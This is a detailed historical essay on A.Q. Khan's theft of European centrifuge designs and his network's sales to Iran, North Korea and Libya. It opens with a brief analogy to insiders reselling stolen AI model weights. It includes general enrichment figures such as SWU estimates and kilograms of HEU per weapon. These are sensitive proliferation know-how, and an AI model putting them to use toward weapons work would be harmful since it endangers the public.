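# The A.Q. Khan network and the private resale of state weapons secrets

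## Enriched uranium, Pakistan's bomb and the designs Khan took from Europe

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who, with business partners, sold uranium-enrichment technology abroad from the late 1980s until 2003. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) records that Iran and Libya have admitted dealing with the network. North Korea denies doing so, although Khan confessed to that sale too. Much of what he sold came from Pakistan's nuclear programme, which had grown from designs that Khan took from a European company in the 1970s. The case raises the general question of whether people inside a state that has stolen a secret can sell it again.

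The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and whoever holds the file can run and alter the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. If a state stole a frontier model's weights, some of the state's own employees would have access to a copy and might look for buyers, as Khan did.

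### Why the uranium is the hard part

Natural uranium will not work in a bomb. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3 or 4%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), but weapon builders usually want about 90%, because the amount they need falls steeply as the enrichment rises. In *Peddling Peril*, the proliferation analyst Albright estimates that a crude weapon requires several hundred kilograms of 20% material, or 15 to 20 kilograms at 90%.

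Ordinary chemistry barely separates the two isotopes, so a plant has to exploit the small difference in their mass. This is slow and expensive, and it tends to determine how long a uranium weapons programme takes. In the early summer of 1981, State Department analysts thought Pakistan could probably already build a workable device, but they did not expect its enrichment plant to produce enough material for a test until 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

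The United States built enormous plants to produce its first enriched uranium. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the MIT researcher R. Scott Kemp on the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. A plant that small is easy to hide, which made good centrifuge designs worth stealing.

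A gas centrifuge is a tube, the rotor, that spins very fast. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that readily becomes a gas. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall, so the gas nearer the axis ends up slightly richer in uranium-235, and the machine draws off the richer and poorer portions separately. One pass enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many groups of machines, called stages, piping the richer gas on to the next stage and the poorer gas back to an earlier one. Each machine handles only a little gas, so each stage needs many of them side by side. The linked array is called a cascade, and a useful plant has thousands of centrifuges.

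The standard measure of enrichment is the separative work unit (SWU), which combines the quantity of material with how far the plant shifts its isotope mix. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* cites a study for the Japanese government which supposed that North Korea could make 60 kilograms of 90% HEU by running 2,700 centrifuges for three years. Western officials who evaluated the study put the necessary work at about 4,000 SWU a year, or 12,000 SWU in all, which is about 200 SWU per kilogram. A weapon containing 15 to 20 kilograms therefore takes 3,000 to 4,000 SWU. Producing that much in a year would take between 1,500 and 4,000 simple machines that each deliver one or two SWU a year. Machines built to the designs Khan saw in 1974 could each deliver an estimated 2 to 5 SWU a year, so a plant would need fewer of them.

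### Khan at FDO and Almelo

Centrifuge technology had already spread between several countries before Khan encountered it. Soviet forces captured the engineer Gernot Zippe at the end of the Second World War, and he worked on centrifuges in a Soviet laboratory. He returned to the West in 1956 and shared what he knew with German and American programmes. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed by treaty to pool their centrifuge work, and the next year their industrial partners founded Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power reactors. At the time, Europeans worried more about depending on the United States for reactor fuel than about who else might want a machine that could also make HEU.

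Khan came to this industry as a metallurgist. He had left India for Pakistan at sixteen, moved to Europe in 1961, studied in West Berlin and Delft, and earned a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven in Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did contract work for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), Urenco's Dutch partner. A former fellow student who headed FDO's metallurgy department hired him after his professors recommended him warmly.

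Khan's nationality should have been an obstacle, because Urenco's rules required a committee of the three governments to approve any outsider who would see the kind of classified information that circulated at FDO. According to Albright, who draws on a secret 1979 Dutch government report, FDO avoided this requirement by stating that Khan would do only metallurgical research and would see nothing classified highly enough to need the committee's approval. A security officer at the Ministry of Economic Affairs then cleared him for low-level Dutch information, but not British or German information.

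The limit had little effect in practice. Khan visited Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, near the German border, within a week of starting work. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, dates this visit to 8 May 1972 and notes that Khan had no official clearance for the plant but went there many times with his employers' consent. Almelo's rules were strict on paper, but the Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes workers without full clearance routinely passing through a centrifuge building that contained a snack shop, and colleagues who thought nothing of seeing Khan walk by with a notebook.

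His best opportunity came late in 1974. UCN was rushing to set up a German centrifuge, the G-2, and had more German documents than it could handle. Khan knew German and Dutch, so FDO assigned him to help translate them. For 16 days, in a restricted temporary building nicknamed the "brain box", he had unsupervised access to the designs of the G-1 and the more advanced G-2. An older account, Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, gives 17 days and adds that the plant then politely but firmly told him to leave.

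Khan also took papers home. He volunteered his wife to translate from Dutch into English, and FDO accepted although she had no clearance. According to the 1979 report, quoted by the Dutch radio programme VPRO Argos in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), the papers described how to manufacture particular components, and some were classified "confidential". The investigators concluded that Khan had been in a position to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. At each step, an employer or a colleague had given him access.

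### The letter to Bhutto and Veerman's warning

India tested its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help. Bhutto had already begun a secret weapons programme, and Pakistan was trying to buy a French plant to extract plutonium, the usual alternative to enriched uranium in bombs. Bhutto wrote in the margin of the letter, "He seems to be talking sense", and had officials check Khan's credentials. Over the Christmas break Khan travelled to Pakistan and made the case to Bhutto for enriched uranium. According to Breivik and Toft, the Pakistanis then asked him to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. In early 1975 the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) started a secret centrifuge project.

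It is less certain than this story suggests that Khan volunteered rather than being recruited. The Dutch investigators of 1979 thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him at FDO. But Urenco officials suspected that Pakistani agents had approached him early in his time there, and a UCN employee who visited component suppliers in 1974 found that Khan had already been making inquiries at the same firms. The evidence suggests a volunteer more than a plant, but it does not rule out an earlier approach. By Laufer's dating, the letter came before the 16 days, so Khan had already offered his services to Bhutto when he began working with the German drawings.

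During 1975 Khan reportedly sent centrifuge information and suppliers' names steadily to S.A. Butt, an official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels who handled the purchasing. Some of the orders exposed the operation. In August Butt asked an American-owned firm about a frequency converter, the device that powers a centrifuge and holds its speed steady. A Dutch company had developed that type of converter specifically for Urenco. That autumn a French company received an embassy order that its staff could trace to a particular UCN report. Khan also asked UCN's suppliers odd questions at a nuclear trade fair in Basel. In October FDO moved him to less sensitive work.

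Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, later told investigators that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Accounts differ on when Veerman raised the alarm. He said in interviews that he told his superiors in 1975. Dutch interior ministry officials reviewed the surviving files for *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) and found that he telephoned FDO's parent company twice that year, anonymously, and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The officials could not establish whether he named Khan. He made specific accusations only in September 1976, to the company's directors and a security service officer, nine months after Khan had left the country. FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, and the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his reports were connected with the dismissal.

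A warning did reach the company in time, but in a form that was easy to ignore. Veerman was cautious because he knew that Khan was on good terms with his manager. Dutch ministers and security officials also suspected Khan by the autumn of 1975, but they did not arrest him. On 15 December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with his family, ostensibly on holiday, and some weeks later he posted his resignation.

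### What he carried home

According to Laufer, Khan took copied blueprints for centrifuges and other components, and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. Breivik and Toft also list assembly instructions. The accounts differ on which machines the blueprints showed. Breivik and Toft name an early Dutch model, the CNOR, and possibly the German G-1 and G-2. Albright writes that Khan obtained detailed designs of the Dutch SNOR and CNOR and the German G-2. He adds that Khan learned something about a newer Dutch centrifuge, the M-4 or 4-M, and most likely about the German G-4.

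The 4-M was politically awkward because Dutch governments had maintained for years that only outdated technology had leaked. The secret 1979 report listed translation and metallurgical work for the 4-M among Khan's assignments. The Dutch nuclear-history archive Kernenergie in Nederland points out that the version parliament received in 1980 did not mention the machine. The ministries published the original only in December 2005, after Argos had broadcast parts of it, according to the page for the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

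Pakistan's own centrifuges also provide evidence of what Khan took. The first production model, the P-1, has an aluminium rotor, and its successor, the P-2, has a rotor of stronger steel. There is little argument that the P-2 descends from the German G-2, but the P-1's origin is disputed. Laufer derives it from the German G-1, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, at first. But the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* quoted a senior official who had worked on the Iranian and Libyan investigations calling that a mistake. *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005), by the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade, summarises the newsletter's findings that the P-1's "finger prints" were Dutch and that some of its features closely resembled the 4-M.

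Albright also traces the P-1 to a Dutch design and explains that PAEC chose it because it was easier to build than the German models. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times, in *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, that the two types of equipment in Libya followed designs from Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate, which would fit a Dutch P-1 and a German P-2. The Dutch origin looks better supported, though people close to Urenco still described the P-1 as a G-1.

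No court ever established what Khan took. In 1983 Dutch judges sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but the charge concerned only two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for centrifuge details. An appeal court quashed the conviction because he had not properly received the summons, and the criminal file has since vanished. Dutch officials wrote in their public report of 1980 that they could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secret data, but they found it plausible that Pakistan had acquired sensitive knowledge through him. The case against Khan therefore rests on his access, the orders that followed and the similarity of the machines. This circumstantial evidence is strong and hard to reconcile with his claim that he developed the P-1 and P-2 from general information.

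### From drawings to a working plant

Khan joined PAEC in 1976, and within months Bhutto gave him a separate enrichment laboratory, with its plant at Kahuta. It was called Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) from 1981. Pakistani industry could not produce the special metals or precision parts that centrifuges need. Khan did not try to develop that capacity at home because, he later wrote, it would have "cost an enormous amount of time", and he thought the project would have died early. He instead bought the plant piece by piece from European firms, many of which he knew from his years at FDO, and for this purpose the list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints.

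Most of the sellers were willing. Breivik and Toft report that two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes of hard steel, while a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, *The Khan Affair* (1980), gives the number as 6,500. Dutch officials asked the companies not to deliver the tubes, but no export ban applied, and the order was too large for the firms to give up. Many of the goods were "dual use", meaning they also had ordinary industrial purposes. Pakistan also ordered high-frequency inverters, which drive the centrifuge motors, and British officials understood why too late to stop the orders. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), the Pakistanis soon learned to copy the inverters and make their own. Until 1978, American analysts had assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium for its bomb.

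Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, but Breivik and Toft write that Kahuta was not fully operational until 1984, because it ran into technical problems for which nobody would sell a solution. Under political pressure the staff put speed before precision, and centrifuges broke down and had to be replaced. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough HEU for a weapon. Western intelligence agencies later estimated a pre-1992 capacity of 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year. At 200 SWU per kilogram, that would be 45 to 75 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for roughly two to five bombs. PAEC, not Khan's laboratory, developed Pakistan's first generation of weapons. Pakistan tested nuclear devices in 1998.

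China also helped Pakistan. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), drawing on Washington Post reporting, traces this help to a 1976 meeting between Mao Zedong and Bhutto. That September, Khan travelled to Beijing with the Pakistani delegation to Mao's funeral and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the European technology. (Unredacted calls it gaseous diffusion, evidently a slip for centrifuges.) Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant, and China supplied Pakistan with UF6. Pakistan was therefore passing the stolen technology to another country as state policy less than a year after Khan left Amsterdam.

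Khan said the exchange went much further. In *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, Smith and Warrick report his claim that a Pakistani military aircraft left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 carrying five steel boxes with enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs, along with a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested. China has always denied this, and Khan wrote his account under house arrest, when he had a strong motive to show that others had spread weapons technology too. But US officials say they had known of the transfer for decades. Documents from the National Security Archive (2004) show that State Department analysts concluded in 1983 that China was helping Pakistan with fissile material and possibly with weapon design. The Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* reports that Chinese scientists were at Kahuta in 1984.

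How much the theft contributed is debatable. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) reviews centrifuge development in twenty countries and argues that nearly any state can build a basic machine without foreign help. If so, Pakistan might have succeeded alone. In an early American study, engineers at Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* cites Pakistan as an example. The Dutch officials of 1980 also spoke of a considerable gain in time. It seems safest to conclude that the designs and the supplier list saved Pakistan years on a project it might eventually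 have completed anyway. Even with the drawings, the suppliers, Chinese assistance and Khan himself, Kahuta took about eight years to reach full operation.

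## How a laboratory director came to control state secrets, and who knew of the sales

The arrangements that let Khan buy a centrifuge plant abroad also let him sell the technology. Pakistan needed someone who could get around foreign export controls quickly and secretly, so its leaders freed him from most of the checks that applied to other officials. For more than twenty years, they had no effective control over what he sent out of the country.

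### A laboratory outside the ordinary rules

In 1976 Khan left PAEC for his own laboratory, which was outside the normal chain of command. Prime Minister Bhutto directed the weapons programme himself. A small office handled money and security problems for both organisations but had no power to regulate them. General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto in 1977, feared foreign spies and ordered more secrecy within the programme, which gave Khan even more freedom. This account comes from *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), which appears to be a blog's copy of a chapter from a 2007 dossier by the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies.

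According to another chapter, reposted as *end of aq network* (2009), Khan reported directly to Bhutto, then to Zia, and from 1988 to President Ghulam Ishaq Khan. In 1993 the army chief took over and had one of his generals coordinate the programme. On paper KRL reported to that general, but the heads of his two nuclear directorates had no legal authority to audit the laboratory or question its activities. PAEC had undergone regular audits since the 1950s, but KRL had much more financial freedom. Khan could spend largely at his own discretion until 1996, when the army chief ordered the first such inquiry into KRL's accounts.

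Khan had similar freedom over cargo. KRL held import and export privileges that no other Pakistani organisation had, and only the president could question what was in a shipment or why Khan needed it. Clary (2004), in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, writes that Khan could order planes to pick up parts and get containers through customs. As the laboratory branched out into missiles, mines and artillery, he had reason to charter more aircraft. The Afghan war also helped, because weapons for the resistance passed secretly through Pakistan in the 1980s and officials had learned not to ask about arms shipments. Nobody checked Khan's foreign travel either, and the government treated his itinerary as a national secret.

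The people who might have noticed Khan's sales depended on him. KRL's security staff reported to him. The army selected the officers it posted there, but most had retired or were about to, and they could expect money and privileges for as long as Khan found them useful. Clary says the same of officers who hoped for a job after retirement. Four agencies screened new recruits to the nuclear establishment, but only their own organisations screened its top officials, so Khan in effect vouched for himself and his closest deputies. The main military intelligence agency, the Directorate of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), had orders to protect the programme from foreign spies but not to find out whether Khan was selling anything.

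By the mid-1980s Khan also had equipment to sell, because KRL was moving from the P-1 centrifuge to the P-2, which left it with surplus P-1 machines and parts. He was also ordering more components than Pakistan's plant required, and apparently nobody in the government noticed.

Rivalry with PAEC made oversight harder. Krepon (2012), in *The Battle of the Khans*, describes how Zia played Khan against PAEC's chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan, favouring each in turn. KRL employed at least 20 journalists to promote itself and run down its competitor. As Pakistan prepared its nuclear tests in May 1998, Khan reportedly wrote to the prime minister calling the PAEC team "carpenters and blacksmiths" and asking to lead a joint team. The army chief gave the job to PAEC but let Khan attend. Some of these stories come from people who disliked Khan. Noor (2023), in *Book Review*, notes that one recent history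 of the programme draws on an interview with Munir Ahmad Khan. The rivalry gave Khan a reason to hide his dealings from other Pakistani scientists. PAEC, and some of its younger staff on loan to KRL, warned the government many times that Khan would cause a huge embarrassment, but officials put the warnings down to jealousy.

Khan's fame protected him even when officials took warnings about him seriously. He received Pakistan's highest civilian honour in 1996 and again in 1999. In 1989 the head of the ISI told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai, and the president advised Khan to be careful and stay clear of the ISI. The political leadership soon dropped the 1996 inquiry. In 1998 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif ordered another, which produced hundreds of pages on Khan's assets and bank accounts but led to no significant action. A secret 120-page report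 in 2000 listed $8 million in various accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu. A former case manager at the anti-corruption bureau said that the bureau lacked the political power to indict a national hero, and that a case would have exposed state secrets. Pakistan's leaders therefore had ample evidence that Khan was corrupt, whatever they knew about the sales.

### Why he sold

Corera (2006), in *Shopping for Bombs*, doubts that greed explains much of what Khan did. Corera, a BBC correspondent who asked people who knew Khan about his motives, thinks Khan could have become very rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own purchases, without the risk of selling to others. Khan also received less than a quarter of the roughly $3 million Iran paid in its first deal in 1987, so his share would have been under $750,000. The argument is weaker for the later deals. In 1990 an intermediary asked Iraq,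 on Khan's behalf, for $5 million in advance plus a 10% commission on everything the network procured, and Clary cites estimates that Libya paid KRL between $50 million and $100 million.

Corera puts more weight on resentment. Western governments had tried since the late 1970s to stop Khan's work for Pakistan, and he came to hate the idea of a few nuclear states telling others they could not have the bomb. The technical papers on centrifuges that KRL scientists published from 1987 are some evidence for this. They revealed details that Western governments wanted to keep secret, and Khan explained in them that he wished "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy", as Breivik and Toft report. But Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, point out that the papers may also have advertised what he had to offer, so they are equally good evidence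 of a commercial motive.

Albright and Hinderstein also list pan-Islamic feeling, a wish to strengthen the Muslim world, among Khan's motives. Khan said his early life as a Muslim in India and his move to Pakistan had shaped such views, and most of his known customers were Muslim countries, though North Korea was not. He also offered help to Iraq soon after its eight-year war with Iran, while Iran was already a customer. In *Pakistan's Bomb*, a review of the book *The Nuclear Jihadist*, Hibbs (2008) objects that Khan "was never a jihadist". Religious sympathy may have influenced whom he approached, but it does not explain the pattern of sales.

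A less personal motive was to keep his suppliers in business. Khan did not attend the 1987 meeting with the Iranians, but several of his business partners did. It seemed to Corera that they were largely driving the deal, having already made money supplying Pakistan and realized that other countries might pay too. The selling also began when KRL had a surplus of old machines, which fits this account. The dossier adds a possible grievance against Zia, who summoned and rebuked Khan after he told an Indian journalist in spring 1987 that Pakistan could make a nuclear weapon. The first known contacts with Iran date from the same year, but only the timing connects them to the rebuke.

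### Was he a "free actor"?

Pakistan's official position is that Khan and his associates deceived the state. In a 2004 article, Clary called the evidence "indeterminate" and wrote that neither this account nor the opposite theory made coherent sense. His later master's-level study for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005), argues instead that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes him as finding no proof that the state knew of the transfers. He argued that the dangers to Pakistan were "too great, the benefits too small", whereas the money in accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland showed that Khan and his partners had gained.

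The thesis explains well how one man could have done it, because the guards, the privileges and the missing audits were all real. It is weaker on what others knew. Outsiders have never been able to question Khan or his detained colleagues directly, so we would expect a lack of proof whether or not generals were involved. One of Clary's advisers was Feroz Hassan Khan, whose history of the Pakistani bomb portrays A.Q. Khan, in Krepon's summary, as a vain and underperforming showman. Clary has written that he attended early interviews for that book. Clary may still have been right about A.Q. Khan, but he was working close to people who had a low opinion of the man.

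Many officials in Washington and Delhi thought Pakistan's government must have known about the sales, because they lasted for well over a decade and some of the cargo probably travelled on military aircraft. Albright and Hinderstein report that many experts doubted Khan's claim to have acted alone and thought he made it to spare the government further embarrassment.

Khan's own statements do not settle who knew of the sales, because he changed them to suit his situation. When the heads of the ISI and the army's nuclear directorate confronted him in late 2003, he reportedly threatened to expose everyone if they indicted him, and said that every army chief since Zia had known. In his televised confession of February 2004, which he had negotiated along with a pardon, he took full responsibility and said the government had authorised nothing. He later retracted it. According to Arms Control Wonk's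 *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011), he went on to name the ISI and the nuclear directorate as his partners, then claimed that foreign suppliers had acted on their own. General Pervez Musharraf, who became army chief in 1998 and took power in a coup the next year, also has an obvious interest in the official version. It makes more sense to look at what each customer got and which officials were dealing with that country at the time.

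### Iran

Iran first asked the Pakistani government for nuclear help. Zia's aides say he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians without giving them anything substantial. He wanted good relations with Tehran, but he also depended on American military aid and did not want more scrutiny of Pakistan's own nuclear programme. In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions signed an agreement on peaceful cooperation, which included training for at least six Iranians. Khan's associates made their private deal with Iran in Dubai the same year, apparently after Iranian intelligence agents had looked for another route to Pakistan's nuclear technology.

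The evidence that comes closest to implicating the state concerns General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991. He favoured an alliance with Iran and Afghanistan in "strategic defiance" of the United States. Robert Oakley, then US ambassador, and Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said Beg threatened to transfer nuclear technology to Iran if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denies approving any transfer but has confirmed that Pakistan and Iran held serious nuclear discussions.

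Benazir Bhutto, the daughter of the prime minister who had recruited Khan, was prime minister for part of this time. Two unnamed former officials said that in 1989 Iran's president, Hashemi Rafsanjani, asked for her consent to a nuclear deal that Beg had initiated, and that she told Rafsanjani and Beg she did not approve. Beg said instead that the Iranians approached her and offered $4 billion. He also said that Iran would have paid $6 billion or more. Khan's 1987 sale brought in about $3 million, so either these figures are badly inflated, as the dossier suggests, or the two governments were discussing something far larger than used centrifuge parts.

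Talks continued after Benazir Bhutto lost office in 1990. Several sources described a 1991 agreement, under Beg's successor, to exchange weapons-related technology for Iranian oil. Oakley said that Prime Minister Sharif and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan told Rafsanjani that Pakistan would not carry it out. But the network made a second, larger sale in 1993–94, during Bhutto's second term. Hibbs reports that she said around that time, not for attribution, that she was "not in charge" of technical decisions about enrichment, which lay with A.Q. Khan, PAEC and the military. In later interviews for a book that Hibbs reviews, she contributed to the account that she had opposed Beg's plans to sell and that he had gone around her.

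Clary objects that the dates do not fit Beg, since the first sale came while Zia was still in charge and the dealings may have lasted into the mid-1990s, after Beg had retired. This is a good argument against Beg as the organiser, but a weaker one against him as a protector, because he was already the army's vice chief under Zia. Khan's own story about Iran is hard to believe. He told Musharraf in 2004 that two senior aides of Benazir Bhutto, both dead by then, had persuaded him to help the Iranians. The ISI had already intercepted letters in which he advised the Iranians to blame only people who had died.

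Senior Pakistanis talked to Iran about nuclear technology, and at least one of them probably wanted to sell it. No one has produced an order telling Khan to sell it, but he could reasonably have believed that powerful people would not mind if he did.

### North Korea

The case for official involvement is stronger with North Korea, because the Pakistani state was openly doing business there. Pakistan wanted a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead deep into India, and KRL was responsible for liquid-fuelled missiles. Pakistani officials went to see a prototype of North Korea's No-dong missile in 1992. Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993 and secured an agreement on missile technology, and in November 1995 the two countries apparently agreed on the sale of 12 to 25 missiles. Khan supplied North Korea with centrifuges in the late 1990s.

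Many analysts suspect that Pakistan traded centrifuges for North Korean missiles. In 1996 Pakistan's foreign reserves covered only three weeks of imports, and Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean who defected, said that the two countries made such a deal that summer. Successive Pakistani governments have said that Pakistan paid $210 million in cash. It could probably have afforded this, since its arms imports at the time came to $819 million and its annual defence budget to about $3 billion. Clary adds that by 1997 Pakistan already had better solid-fuelled missiles from China. But there is little public evidence that North Korea paid Khan for centrifuges, and the Pakistani government would have had strong reason to publish such evidence. If North Korea did not pay him money, it presumably gave something else in exchange, and missile technology is the obvious candidate.

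A swap need not have been government policy. Khan was competing with PAEC to supply Pakistan's missiles, and he may have offered centrifuges to speed up North Korean deliveries. KRL tested the Ghauri, a version of the No-dong, in April 1998, a year before PAEC could field its solid-fuelled rival. The missile shipments also gave him a way to hide centrifuge transfers. Pakistani military aircraft were already flying secretly between the two countries, and adding crates to an authorised shipment would have been much easier than arranging a separate one.

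Still, someone senior very likely knew of the sales. The army had dominated nuclear oversight since 1977, and it closely followed the missile purchases. Musharraf wrote in his memoir that early in 1999, as army chief, he learned that North Korean nuclear experts posing as missile engineers had received secret briefings at KRL. He summoned Khan but took no further action after Khan denied it. In 2000, after a foreign tip-off, the ISI raided a chartered aircraft bound for North Korea and found nothing, apparently because someone had warned Khan. The raid and the warning suggest that one part of the state was trying to stop Khan while someone else in it was helping him.

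In July 2011 the Washington Post published a letter that Khan had given to Simon Henderson, a British journalist. If genuine, it would implicate the army's leadership. It is dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a secretary of North Korea's ruling party. According to Rediff (2011), Jon tells Khan in the letter that the North Koreans have paid $3 million to the army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, and $500,000 and three sets of diamonds and rubies to General Zulfiqar Khan. Jon asks A.Q. Khan to give agreed documents and components to an embassy official. A North Korean plane would collect them after delivering missile parts.

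Both generals denied it. Karamat told Reuters that he "would have to be mad to sanction transfer of technology", according to The Express Tribune's *N Korea bribed Pakistan for nuclear secrets*. As army chief, he had ordered the 1996 inquiry into KRL, though two years before the date on the letter. Pakistani officials called the letter a fake, and DW's *Nuclear conspiracy* reports that Henderson lacked the resources to verify it. Senior American and other Western officials told the Post they thought the letter authentic, but The Hindu notes that the paper could not independently verify the details.

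The most careful published reading of the letter comes from an anonymous non-proliferation specialist, in comments posted on Arms Control Wonk. The specialist thought the letter genuine, mainly because parts of it hurt Khan. It shows him personally arranging shipments, though he had been blaming foreign suppliers. It also describes the ISI obstructing his trade with North Korea, which does not fit his claim that the ISI was his partner. According to the letter, the ISI even tried to kill his North Korean contact and killed the man's wife by mistake. These are fair points, but a forger working for Khan might have included some awkward details to make the letter convincing, and Khan had a strong motive to release it.

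If the letter is genuine, Khan bought protection from individuals at the top of the army, and the rest of the state may not have known. The letter would not show that Pakistan sold centrifuges as a matter of policy. The specialist read the cash and jewels as bribes because a payment to the state would have gone to an office, not to two generals. An army chief would also not need a bribe to carry out his own government's decision.

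### Libya

There is much less reason to suspect that the Pakistani state decided to sell to Libya. Clary finds it hard to imagine what Pakistan would have gained strategically, and he thinks the estimated $50–100 million was too little money for the risk, given that Saudi Arabia reportedly paid China $3 billion for a few dozen missiles. Corera thinks Pakistani officials had a pretty good idea of the North Korean barter but calls the Libyan deal "much more of a private-sector model". The network bought or made many of the parts outside Pakistan, so there was less for Pakistani officials to see. But it also sold Libya a bomb design that Pakistan had apparently received from China, and no private businessman should ever have had such a document.

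### New controls and Khan's removal

Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 made it pointless to keep hiding the programme and showed how rudimentary the command over it was. In 1999 the military created the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), the directorate that would later investigate Khan, to oversee the nuclear organisations. A National Command Authority above it took the main decisions. The SPD began screening staff alongside the existing agencies, and Khan now needed formal approval for all foreign travel and business. Other gaps stayed open for years. Officials had been circulating a draft export-control law since 2000, but it was still not in force when Khan confessed in 2004. *Islamabads Nuclear Posture its Premises* (2019) counts the exposure of his network, the September 11 attacks and a near-war with India in 2001–02 as three crises that severely complicated the reforms but ultimately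 helped them.

Khan resisted the new rules. In autumn 2000 the ISI reported that he was trying to arrange a secret flight that would refuel both ways at Zahedan, an Iranian city known for smuggling. He refused to discuss the trip. Musharraf lost patience, and in March 2001 he retired Khan from KRL with a ceremony and made him a special adviser on "strategic and KRL affairs", with the rank of a federal minister.

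The sales continued because Khan no longer needed the director's office. His business apparently moved to Dubai, where his partners already worked, and he still had loyal subordinates at KRL. In 2002 he travelled to Mali and other African countries with several senior KRL staff, probably in connection with the Libyan order. The government had not prosecuted him or even publicly accused him of wrongdoing, so associates had little to fear from continuing to work with him. The tighter controls also came too late for information that had already left the laboratory. When CNN asked Musharraf how the technology could have got out without his knowledge, he answered, "Nuclear technology is in computers, on paper and in the minds of people." In late 2003, when investigators were already questioning him, Khan wrote to Iran that he would soon be back in business.

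### Between a private sale and a state sale

A Business Standard review of Hassan Abbas's book on the affair sets out three possibilities: Khan ran a rogue operation alone, he ran one with a few military and political leaders, or the state sanctioned the sales. According to a review in Dawn, Abbas blames individuals and institutions, not the state, for the dealings with Iran and Libya, but suggests that the state was partly complicit in those with North Korea. The evidence supports something close to this, although the state seems less innocent over Iran than Abbas suggests. Fitzpatrick (2007), who edited the IISS dossier, said in his testimony to the US Congress, *Nuclear Black Markets*, that Khan had blurred the lines between private crime and state-authorised activity.

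Pakistan's government was most involved in the transfers to China, since it chose to share centrifuge technology itself. It also authorised the missile trade with North Korea, and some senior officers probably knew that centrifuges were going there, whether or not anyone paid them to keep quiet. Pakistan's leaders argued among themselves about a deal with Iran and reportedly refused one at least twice, while Khan's partners went ahead and sold. The Libyan sales were closest to ordinary private business, but Khan had the secrets he sold only because the Pakistani state had given him a laboratory and then repeatedly decided not to look at what he was doing with it.

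## How the network bought, made and shipped centrifuge parts

Khan could sell through the brokers, financiers and front companies that already supplied Kahuta. They knew how to find centrifuge parts and move them across borders, and many were willing to do so for other customers. According to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, most people in the export business had long supplied Pakistan's own programme, and the Europeans among them earned much more from the exports.

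### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s KRL had surplus P-1 machines, and Khan's excess orders added goods that other countries might want. The size of the excess is uncertain, and some of it may have gone straight to Dubai for storage rather than to Pakistan. While the network exported goods, Pakistan kept importing spare parts and special materials for itself through largely separate channels.

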